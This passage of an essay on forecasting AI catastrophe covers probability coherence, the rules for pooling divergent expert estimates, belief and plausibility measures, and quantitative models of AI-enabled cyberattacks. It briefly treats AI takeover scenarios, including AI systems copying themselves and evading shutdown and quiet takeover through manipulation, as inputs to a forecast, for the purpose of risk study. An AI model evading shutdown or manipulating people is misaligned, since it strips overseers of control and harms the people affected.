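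The spread matters if the forecaster can find out more before deciding. Suppose the forecaster whose six steps are all at 10% or all at 90% is considering a $10 billion safety programme that would halve the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe. At the mean probability of 26.6%, the programme saves $13.3 billion on average, for a net gain of $3.3 billion. If a study could first reveal whether the steps are at 10% or 90%, she would pay for the programme only if they were at 90%. Her average gain would rise to $8.3 billion, so the study is worth up to $5 billion. If she knew the probability was exactly 26.6%, the study would be worth nothing.

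The essay therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That is sensible, but a survey that asks for a single number can't show how much such research is worth. One person may answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on chance events that no research could predict. Another may answer 50% because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Research would reduce only his uncertainty. Some respondents said their beliefs had two peaks like his, but the form had room for only one number.

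The lowest figures in such a distribution also deserve little trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound, so a very small figure is suspect if the argument is much more likely than that to be flawed. For example, six steps at 10% each multiply to one in a million. If there is one chance in a thousand that the six-step model is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, that possibility alone adds one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

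### Repairing an inconsistent set

A forecaster can also contradict herself directly. Suppose she puts a 30% chance on proposition A, that by 2035 AI systems will be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown. She puts the chance of B, an AI catastrophe by 2100, at 50% if A is true and 10% if it isn't. On another day somebody asks for her overall chance of B, and she says 10%. By the law of total probability it should be

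0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

Her numbers imply a 15% probability that A and B both happen, which is more than the 10% she gives B. A friend could use this to take her money with no risk, which gamblers call a Dutch book. The friend sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $100 if A and B both happen, and buys from her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if B happens, which leaves the friend $5 ahead. If A and B both happen, the two payments cancel out. If B happens without A, the friend collects another $100, and if B doesn't happen, neither ticket pays.

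She could restore coherence by changing one number, but the four choices are very different.

| Number she changes | Stated | Needed | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of B | 10% | 22% | Her overall estimate was less than half of what it should be |
| Chance of A | 30% | 0% | AI systems certainly won't have this ability by 2035 |
| Chance of B if A is true | 50% | 10% | The ability makes no difference to the danger |
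| Chance of B if A is false | 10% | −7% | Impossible |

She could change several numbers a little instead of changing one a lot. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, calls this minimal mutilation, in which she moves to the coherent set of credences nearest to her own. The result depends on how she measures distance. In Pettigrew's example, an expert on influenza gives a pandemic a credence of 0.5 and no pandemic a credence of 0.1, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Minimising the sum of the squared changes adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, multiplies both by the same factor, giving 0.83 and 0.17.

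The forecaster's conflicting probabilities are 15% for A and B together, 7% for B without A, and 10% for B overall. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 12 points too high. The correction with the smallest sum of squared changes moves each number by four points, to 11%, 3% and 14%. The probability she gives to catastrophe then falls from 50% to 37% if A is true, and from 10% to 4% if A is false.

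Hess and Levine describe a theorem that gives a good reason for this kind of repair. If the measure of distance matches the scoring rule, the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one whatever happens. The scores in the table are the sums of the squared errors on the three probabilities, so lower is better.

| What happens | Her stated numbers | The repaired numbers |
|---|---|---|
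| No catastrophe | 0.0374 | 0.0326 |
| Catastrophe, and A is true | 1.5374 | 1.5326 |
| Catastrophe, and A is false | 1.6974 | 1.6926 |

The theorem does not show that 14% is a better estimate than 22%. She could have kept her other numbers and raised her overall estimate to 22%. That forecast would score better than the repaired one if a catastrophe happens and worse if it doesn't.

The nearest consistent set also depends on how she measures distance. The logarithmic measure that Hess and Levine discuss gives about 15% for B. Minimizing the squared changes to the four numbers she originally stated, two of which are conditional, gives about 17%. She may also trust some of her numbers more than others. The repair gives 18% if her quick overall estimate has a quarter of the weight of the other two probabilities in the sum, and about 11% if it has four times their weight.

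Her reasons for each number should therefore matter more than the choice of formula. The 10% may be a reflex, the kind of small round number people give to any alarming event. Or she may have pictured self-copying AI so vividly that 50% felt natural, much as people give higher probabilities to causes of death when they judge each one separately. She can ask herself which explanation is more likely, but she can't work it out from the repaired figures.

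With dozens of propositions, she would need software to find the nearest coherent set. *Scoring and Searching over Bayesian Networks with Causal and Associative Priors* (2012) describes a method that searches for the joint distribution closest to a user's incoherent beliefs, though it isn't guaranteed to find it. Researchers also use the distance to the nearest coherent set to measure how inconsistent language models are, as in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026).

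A Bayesian network needs no repair because it takes only as many numbers as are needed to determine the joint distribution. For A and B, she would enter 30%, 50% and 10%, and the software would calculate 22% for B. These probabilities are coherent, but she would never have to state her overall estimate of 10% for B, so she might not notice that she disagrees with the result. It is worth asking her for that estimate before showing her the calculated one.

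## Combining the judgments of several people

A forecaster whose own estimates conflict can ask herself which she trusts least, but combining several people's estimates requires a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one. If the people roughly agree, the usual rules give similar results. But the sceptics and the worried group finished the 2023 debates with medians of 0.12% and 20%, and for those two numbers the usual rules give results ranging from well under 1% to 10%.

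### The main rules

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, n:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10.1%. The median is the same, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. If a third forecaster said 1%, the median would be 1% and the mean about 7%.

The geometric mean of odds replaces each probability with its odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, or 0.0012. The rule multiplies everyone's odds and takes the nth root:

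pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The square root of 0.0012 × 0.25 is 0.0173, and odds of 0.0173 are a probability of 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this rule as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, a drop from 1% to 0.1% is as large as a drop from 50% to 9%.

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.0173 (a probability of 1.7%) become 0.0023 (0.23%).

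The table shows what happens to each answer if one of the groups changes its mind.

| Rule | 0.12% and 20% | 0.0012% and 20% | 0.12% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 10.0% | 20.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.17% | 2.8% |
| The same, extremized (power 1.5) | 0.23% | 0.007% | 0.47% |

When sceptics lower their probabilities a hundredfold, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls a lot. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are, and some of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did give zero.

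The right rule depends on why the people disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when one of several possibilities holds and each number is correct for one of them. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" may be 30% likely if the speaker means the English city and 80% likely if she means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim is 55% likely. Similarly, for a reader who thinks one of the two groups is right about AI but has no idea which, the right probability is the mean, 10.1%. The geometric mean is right when two forecasters repeat the same evidence, or when both overstate their evidence by a factor of two on the logarithmic scale.

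### How the rules did on questions with answers

The best-known test of pooling methods is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the plain geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean and the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in forecasting tournaments.

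Different rules for combining forecasts often give similar accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports on an AI system that made ten forecasts for each of 1,610 questions. The mean of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, both better than the 0.1182 of a single forecast.

These results are a weak guide to AI catastrophe, partly because forecasts on ordinary questions seldom differ as much as 0.12% and 20%. When everyone's answer is between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by only a few percentage points. Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two forecasters, the two methods always give answers on the same side of 50%, so counting correct yes-or-no answers can't show which is better. But decisions about catastrophe depend on the size of the probability. A rule that breaks even at a 1% risk, like the $100 billion one in the earlier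 example, is worth having if the risk is 10.1% or 1.7%, but not if it is 0.23%.

The best amount of extremizing is also uncertain. *aggregating forecasts*, a summary of the 2014 study, gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the best power, fitted to the researchers' own data. Applying the ends of that range to the two groups gives 0.9% and about one in eight million. Extremizing helps when a crowd is too cautious, and nobody knows whether people forecasting extinction are too cautious or too bold. Any method that pushes small probabilities down will also look accurate as long as no catastrophe happens.

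The choice of score favours one rule over another, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains. Suppose a reader tosses a coin to pick one of the two groups and repeats its number. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.819 if a catastrophe happens and 0.020 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean does better in both cases, scoring 0.809 and 0.010. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that under the Brier score the arithmetic mean never does worse than the coin toss does on average, but the geometric mean of odds can. In this example, the geometric mean scores 0.966 if a catastrophe happens. It does have the same guarantee under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster for giving almost no probability to something that then happens.

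### Experts who share their sources

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a group's average forecast can be too cautious, meaning too close to 50%. First, random errors near the ends of the scale mostly go one way. Someone who ought to say 1% can be ten points too high but not ten points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. Second, each forecaster moves her estimate towards 50% to allow for what she doesn't know, although other members of the group may know it.

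That second explanation depends on people knowing different things. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine a panel of climate experts who all assign an event a probability of 90%. If each expert started with a much lower probability and raised it because of different private evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%. If they all read the same evidence, it should stay at 90%.

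For two people the calculation is

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

where o₀ is the odds that both would give from their shared information alone, provided that the rest of their evidence is independent. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that defends the arithmetic mean as a quick rule, gives an example in which two experts both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the proposition, and together they should say 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and together they should say 50%.

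The pooled probability for the two groups in the AI debate depends heavily on their starting point. If their evidence were independent, the pooled figure would be 0.03% if they had started from 50%, 2.9% from 1%, and 23% from 0.1%. The last figure is so high because even the sceptics' 0.12% would then be slight evidence of danger. Extremizing away from 50% assumes that an uninformed person would say 50%, which is an odd starting point for human extinction.

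The right pooled probability depends on how much independent evidence the forecasters have, not just on how many forecasters there are. If ten experts each went from 10% to 25% for a different, independent reason, the pooled probability should be 99.98%, but if they all did so because they read the same essay, it should be 25%. AI forecasters are probably much closer to the second case. The participants in the 2022 tournament got the same list of earlier estimates, and the sceptics in 2023 read the same series of essays. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt, but isn't guaranteed to help. Nobody has measured how much information AI forecasters share, and the model doesn't provide an estimate.

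### Pooling one proposition at a time

A panel that estimates the probabilities of many propositions can pool the estimates for each one separately, but the pooled estimates may contradict one another even if each member's own estimates are coherent. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts disagree about which is most likely.

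| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

A reader of the essay replied that one can rescale the numbers to add up to 100%. The answer was that this would raise A's probability from 32.5% to 33.3% only because somebody had also asked about B and C.

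The arithmetic mean avoids this trouble, but it goes wrong on conditional probabilities. Suppose one expert gives powerful AI a 90% chance and a catastrophe a 10% chance if it arrives. Another gives powerful AI a 10% chance and a catastrophe a 90% chance if it arrives. Each puts the total risk at 9%, but averaging the two steps separately gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. The same thing happened with the medians of Carlsmith's reviewers. Their median probabilities for the premises multiplied to about 9%, although their median total was about 3%.

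As with the experts' conditional tree, the solution is to average the chance that powerful AI and catastrophe both happen. That average is 9%, so the pooled chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is 9/50, or 18%. This is well below 50% because the expert who expects powerful AI thinks it is fairly safe, and her estimate gets the most weight when we assume powerful AI arrives.

Pooling can also lose independence that every expert agrees on. If two experts both consider two risks independent, but one puts each risk at 10% and the other puts each at 90%, their average for each risk is 50%. Independence would then give a 25% chance of both, but the average of their probabilities for both is 41%. A panel that agrees to leave an arrow out of a Bayesian network may therefore have to add it to represent the pooled probabilities. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) finds that even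 weak versions of the requirement to preserve independence are very hard to satisfy. Dietrich and List doubt that a pooling rule should preserve every such agreement, since some are accidental, but experts usually have a reason for leaving an arrow out of a network.

### Why no rule has every good property

Three requirements for a pooling rule sound reasonable. The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people give that event, so adding a question about hail shouldn't change the pooled probability of snow. If everyone holds the same opinions, the pooled probabilities should match theirs. If everyone interprets new evidence in the same way, updating before pooling should give the same result as updating after, a property called external Bayesianity.

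Dietrich and List state the classic theorem, which János Aczél, Carl Wagner and Kevin McConway established in the early 1980s. If there are more than two possible worlds, only weighted arithmetic means with the same weights for every event meet the first two requirements.

Weighted arithmetic means fail the third requirement, because the result depends on whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose a warning sign appears that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If each group updates first, the sceptics go from 0.12% to 0.6% and the worried group from 20% to 55.6%, for a mean of 28%. Pooling first gives 10.1%, which updates to 36%. The geometric mean of odds gives 8% in either order, and Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain technical conditions only the geometric family of rules has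 this property. However, the geometric mean of odds fails the first requirement, as its 97.4% total showed.

So with more than two possible worlds, a rule that meets all three requirements must copy one person and ignore everyone else. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) proves a similar result for a wider class of rules when there are at least four possible worlds.

The third requirement is the easiest to give up. The worried group considered the warning sign more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it is a reason to trust the worried group more. Someone who trusted both groups equally at first should now give the worried group a weight of 64%. The weighted mean is then 36%, whether the forecasts are combined before or after updating on the sign. Dietrich and List also think external Bayesianity makes sense only when people share the same information.

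### Whose judgment should count for more

The pooled figure depends heavily on the weights. If the worried group gets 20% of the weight, the arithmetic mean is 4.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.35%. If it gets 80%, the two figures are 16% and 7.9%.

Past accuracy is the obvious basis for weighting people's judgments. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rules that anyone can apply immediately, such as simple averaging, from customised rules that require data on past performance. The data on AI don't clearly favour either experts or superforecasters, since experts forecast AI test scores more accurately but the laboratory trial less accurately.

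One could use both records by trusting AI experts on whether AI will become powerful and superforecasters on whether institutions will cope. But Dietrich and List warn that giving people different weights for different events can produce probabilities that don't add up. In the extreme case, a panel might take one member's 80% probability of war and another's 70% probability of no war, which add up to 150%.

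Organisers can weight people by coherence without waiting for outcomes. They ask each person a set of related questions, measure how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set, and give less weight to people who are further away. If one forecaster's answers are 12 points away and another's are two, weights in inverse proportion to distance would give the second six times the influence. This catches careless answers, but someone who says 0.1% to every question about catastrophe, whatever the condition, is coherent and may not have thought about the questions.

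A third option is to judge people by the reasons they write down. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used scores for forecasters' written explanations to choose the best 20 or 10 of 30 forecasts. Fewer of these selections beat the median of all 30 forecasts than beat the mean, so a good rule for combining forecasts may already provide some of the benefit of selecting them.

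### Belief and Plausibility

A divided group may not need a single probability. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a group's opinion can be a set of probabilities, which for the two camps could be everything from 0.12% to 20%. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a related proposal in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

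Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is the share of sides that the evidence supports, 1/6. Plausibility is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, 4/6. Someone who had to state a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance, and Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind.

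An expert's view then becomes a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty of catastrophe, N is the certainty of no catastrophe, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn divides C by C + N to get a probability.

Triplets could show that people with very different probabilities have the same Belief in catastrophe. Lohn points out that a sceptic at 0.1% might have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a worried expert at 25% might have [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their Beliefs would be the same, and they would disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody has asked the two groups for triplets, though, and Lohn expects their Beliefs to differ, given the arguments they made in 2023.

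### Combining the triplets

Suppose expert A is 15% confident in a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the entries gives three products:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

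The results change if the analyst reads the experts differently.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Dempster: Belief, Plausibility | Yager: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst thinks each expert only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

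Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling, which turns the two triplets in the last row into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

### Objections

Lohn concedes that having several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes", some of them paradoxical, is an important shortcoming. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, Dempster's rule assigns it a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is more sensible but does little to identify the diagnosis.

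Lohn also accepts that the new numbers are as hard to elicit as probabilities, and may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. Lohn's main reason for adopting them is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to be more accurate. But numbers that are easy to misread also make communication less clear. Most people would take Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability, and Lohn warns that this is not always correct.

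Converting a triplet into a probability is another weak point. Dividing C by C + N leaves out ignorance, so the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] becomes a probability of 100%. Tammet and colleagues describe a conversion that splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes and gives 57.5%.

A Bayesian, who uses probability for every kind of uncertainty, can reply that these methods bring back the familiar pooling rules without stating their assumptions. Dempster's 0.042 is exactly what one gets by multiplying the experts' odds after a starting point of 50%:

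0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044, which is a probability of 4.2%

Both experts started at 50%, so their lower estimates mean that each has found evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started at 10%, the same estimates would mean that each had found evidence for one, and the pooled probability would be 28%. If both had based their estimates on the same articles, the pooled probability would be about 17%.

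Yager's rule leads back to the arithmetic mean. Splitting its 0.29 of ignorance equally gives 0.03 + 0.145 = 0.175, halfway between 15% and 20%. That is no coincidence, because for any two experts without ignorance

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

A decision-maker still has to decide how much weight to give the ignorance represented by the gap between Belief and Plausibility. A safety measure that breaks even at a 10% risk looks worth its cost at a Plausibility of 0.32 but not at a Belief of 0.03.

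The Bayesian can also describe the die without new concepts by giving a probability to each possible number of stars on the hidden sides, which treats it as a case of meta-uncertainty. Lohn argues that such distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. This is a fair objection to a smooth curve drawn around a guess, but a triplet also imposes a structure, and the expert still has to make up its numbers.

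Lohn's two extra questions are easier to defend than the formulas for combining the answers, because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Forecasters could answer the questions in a few minutes, and the organisers could keep pooling the probabilities as they do now.

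## Computer models of the whole argument

A pooling rule deals with one proposition at a time, so someone still has to connect the propositions. Several teams have tried to do this with software that holds every proposition, probability and dependence in one place, so that changing one input updates the forecast.

### Mapping the debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began with a map of the debate. Its members built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, read the literature, talked to experts, and drew the disputed questions as boxes joined by arrows. The map covers how machines might reach human-level ability, how suddenly progress might come, whether trained systems would develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control.

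The arrows show how an answer in one part of the map affects answers in other parts. Someone who expects sudden progress should also expect fewer small accidents that would warn people in time. Two people who argue about whether governments would react quickly enough may therefore be disagreeing about the speed of progress.

The map did not produce a probability of catastrophe. The software could store probabilities, but people had to supply them, and a map with dozens of linked questions needs hundreds of conditional probabilities. Meyer's AMTAIR software is an attempt to automate some of this work. The arguments also use different concepts. By some counts there are five partly overlapping views of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and each divides the problem differently.

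### One argument with sliders

In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander, who were working on the project, turned to the more manageable task of modelling a single argument. They put Carlsmith's six premises into Analytica, a program that represents a model as a diagram of linked variables, and published the result online. Users set the probability of each premise with a slider, and the program multiplies the probabilities. Users can also load the answers of any of Carlsmith's reviewers and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

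The program represents the reviewers' disagreement by fitting a curve to their answers on each premise. It then repeatedly draws a value from each of the six curves and multiplies the six values together. About half of the resulting products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

The real reviewers' totals were more spread out than that, and at least three of the 12 were 30% or more. Like the simulation in the "Dissolving" essay, the model draws a probability for each premise independently, so it doesn't capture that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give other premises high probabilities too. With only 12 reviewers, some of the gap may be due to chance. But the model's builders accept that the premises are probably correlated, and they did not include an estimate of the correlation.

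Their model also has a place for the outside view. They describe five comparisons for the user to consider:

- Humans displaced less intelligent species.
- People have often predicted human extinction, and have been wrong so far.
- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history.
- Futurists have a mixed record.
- Predictions about transformative technologies have often been exaggerated.

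The user then rates how strongly such considerations point to catastrophe, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certainty), and chooses how much weight to give them relative to the six premises.

Suppose she gets 5% from the premises and 20% from the outside view. The weighted average is 8.75% if the premises get three times the weight, 12.5% if the weights are equal, and 16.25% if the outside view gets three times the weight. Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop suggested equal weights, which would give the outside view more weight than the default setting did. But the weights are another guess, and the builders say that merging the two views in any deep way is close to impossible.

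Some of the comparisons also don't give a probability of catastrophe. The fate of other species is a reason to expect danger, but the futurists' poor record is only a reason to trust the six premises less, and the user still needs another probability to fall back on. If she enters 0 because futurists are often wrong, she treats a weak argument for danger as evidence of safety.

### What a slider can hide

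The fellows also had trouble fitting stories of AI takeover to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith had acknowledged that a quiet takeover, through manipulation and economic pressure, might not cause a trillion dollars of damage.

They found the later premises hard to estimate for another reason. Even if alignment is hard, a careful company might build a safe system, and that system might help stop a reckless competitor's dangerous one. To set the slider for High-impact failures, a user has to imagine worlds with and without safe systems, with and without early warnings, and with fast and slow progress. She then has to weigh these worlds and add them up in her head, which is harder than the multiplication between premises that the software does for her.

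She also cannot easily use a published forecast for the Timelines premise. Most forecasts are about human-level AI in general, and a system could match people at many short tasks without the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's APS systems have.

The builders base their case for models partly on a dispute over how to decommission old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued about it for decades. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which California wrote into law. This is a good precedent for using models to help opponents talk. It is a weaker precedent for estimating the risk of an AI takeover, because engineers can estimate the cost of removing a platform from experience and nobody has comparable experience of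 a takeover.

### A ransomware attack in six steps

Other researchers have turned to narrower risks, for which they can look up some of the numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method based on scenarios, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they estimate

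yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their main example is a ransomware attack on a small business.

1. **Choose the scenario.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities. The researchers kept nine that were common, realistic and likely to become worse with AI. In this one, a criminal group breaks in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steals the company's data and encrypts its files, then demands money.
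2. **List the parts.** They divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They keep only the steps that would ruin the attack if they failed.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They use past incidents and industry data, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the figures. To test this kind of review, they once gave an expert 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three.
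4. **Choose a measure of AI ability.** They use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. From each they pick five tasks of increasing difficulty.
5. **Ask what AI would change.** For each task, experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and estimate each part of the attack if criminals have that system. Ten parts and five levels of ability make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to do it. They answered, discussed their answers with superforecasters leading the discussion, and answered again.
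6. **Combine the answers.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage and repeats the process many times. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's outlook intact, which the Analytica model doesn't do.

As a made-up example, suppose the chances of breaking in, spreading through the network, stealing the data and encrypting the files are 25%, 50%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps worked. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 5%. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 40%, the overall chance rises to 8%.

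| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $72 million |

No part rises by more than 60%, but the damage rises 3.6 times.

The experts' real estimates varied a lot. They differed much more on the numbers of attackers and attempts, and on the damage, than on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In the combined results, the average damage was higher than the damage in three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high estimates had a large effect on the average.

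Murray and colleagues used human experts for only this scenario, and had a language model play five kinds of expert to fill in the others. They estimated that the AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that their estimates for systems able to solve every task in both tests are probably more relevant now.

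### What the ransomware model leaves out

The method can combine alternative routes to the same goal. If a group has a 20% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and an independent 10% chance of getting in through a software flaw, its chance of getting in by at least one of these routes is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Modellers normally add a leak term, the probability of getting in by some route that isn't in the model, which is like an "everything else" entry on a list of risks. A leak of 5% would raise the total to about 32%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route.

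They also do not model how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. Suppose defenders are equally likely to adapt to AI, leaving 1,000 attempts a year with a 4% chance of success each, or to fail to adapt, leaving 5,000 attempts with a 12% chance each. Multiplying the averages, 3,000 attempts and 8%, gives 240 successful attacks a year. But the two cases produce 40 and 600 successful attacks, which average 320, a third more.

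For forecasting catastrophe, the method's most important omission is extreme cases. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably underestimates risks in which a few rare events cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such risks separately. Their estimates also cover only nine chosen scenarios, so adding them together would not give the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

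### A network tied to a threshold

A company or regulator may care less about the expected damage than about whether a risk is high enough to require action. AI companies have published such thresholds, for example the ability to "significantly enhance" destructive cyberattacks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most of these thresholds are yes-or-no tests of ability that use undefined terms. They propose a Bayesian network whose final node gives probabilities for states such as "Low", "High" and "Intolerable". Analysts would update the network as new test results and incident reports arrive.

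Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. The network they sketch includes AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A simplified version with mostly made-up numbers shows how such a network is used. Suppose half of phishing emails are convincing, and 80% of companies have good filters. Without a good filter, 54% of the convincing emails and 12% of the clumsy ones succeed. Those two figures are the click rates from an experiment Jackson and colleagues cite, which compared automated, personalised emails with ordinary phishing. With a good filter, suppose that the rates fall to 10% and 2%. The overall rate is then

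0.5 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 54%) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%) = 11.4%

An analyst can change one input and see the effect. Good filters everywhere would lower the rate to 6%, while making every email convincing would raise it to 18.8%. She can also reason backwards from an outcome. If an email has succeeded, the chance that it was convincing is 9.4/11.4, or 82%. She can't do this with the ransomware model, because it has only the probabilities needed for the total.

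| | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage will this kind of attack do in a year? | How likely is it that the risk has crossed a threshold? |
| Structure | A separate chain of steps for each scenario | A web of causes, including defences |
| Result | A range of yearly losses | Probabilities for levels of risk |
| Numbers so far | Estimates for nine scenarios | Small illustrative networks |

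Jackson and colleagues say there is still no standard way to turn an AI system's test results into probabilities for the network. One way is to question experts, as Murray and colleagues do, so the two methods could be combined. Even an accurate network would not settle which level of risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

### Dependence between the parts

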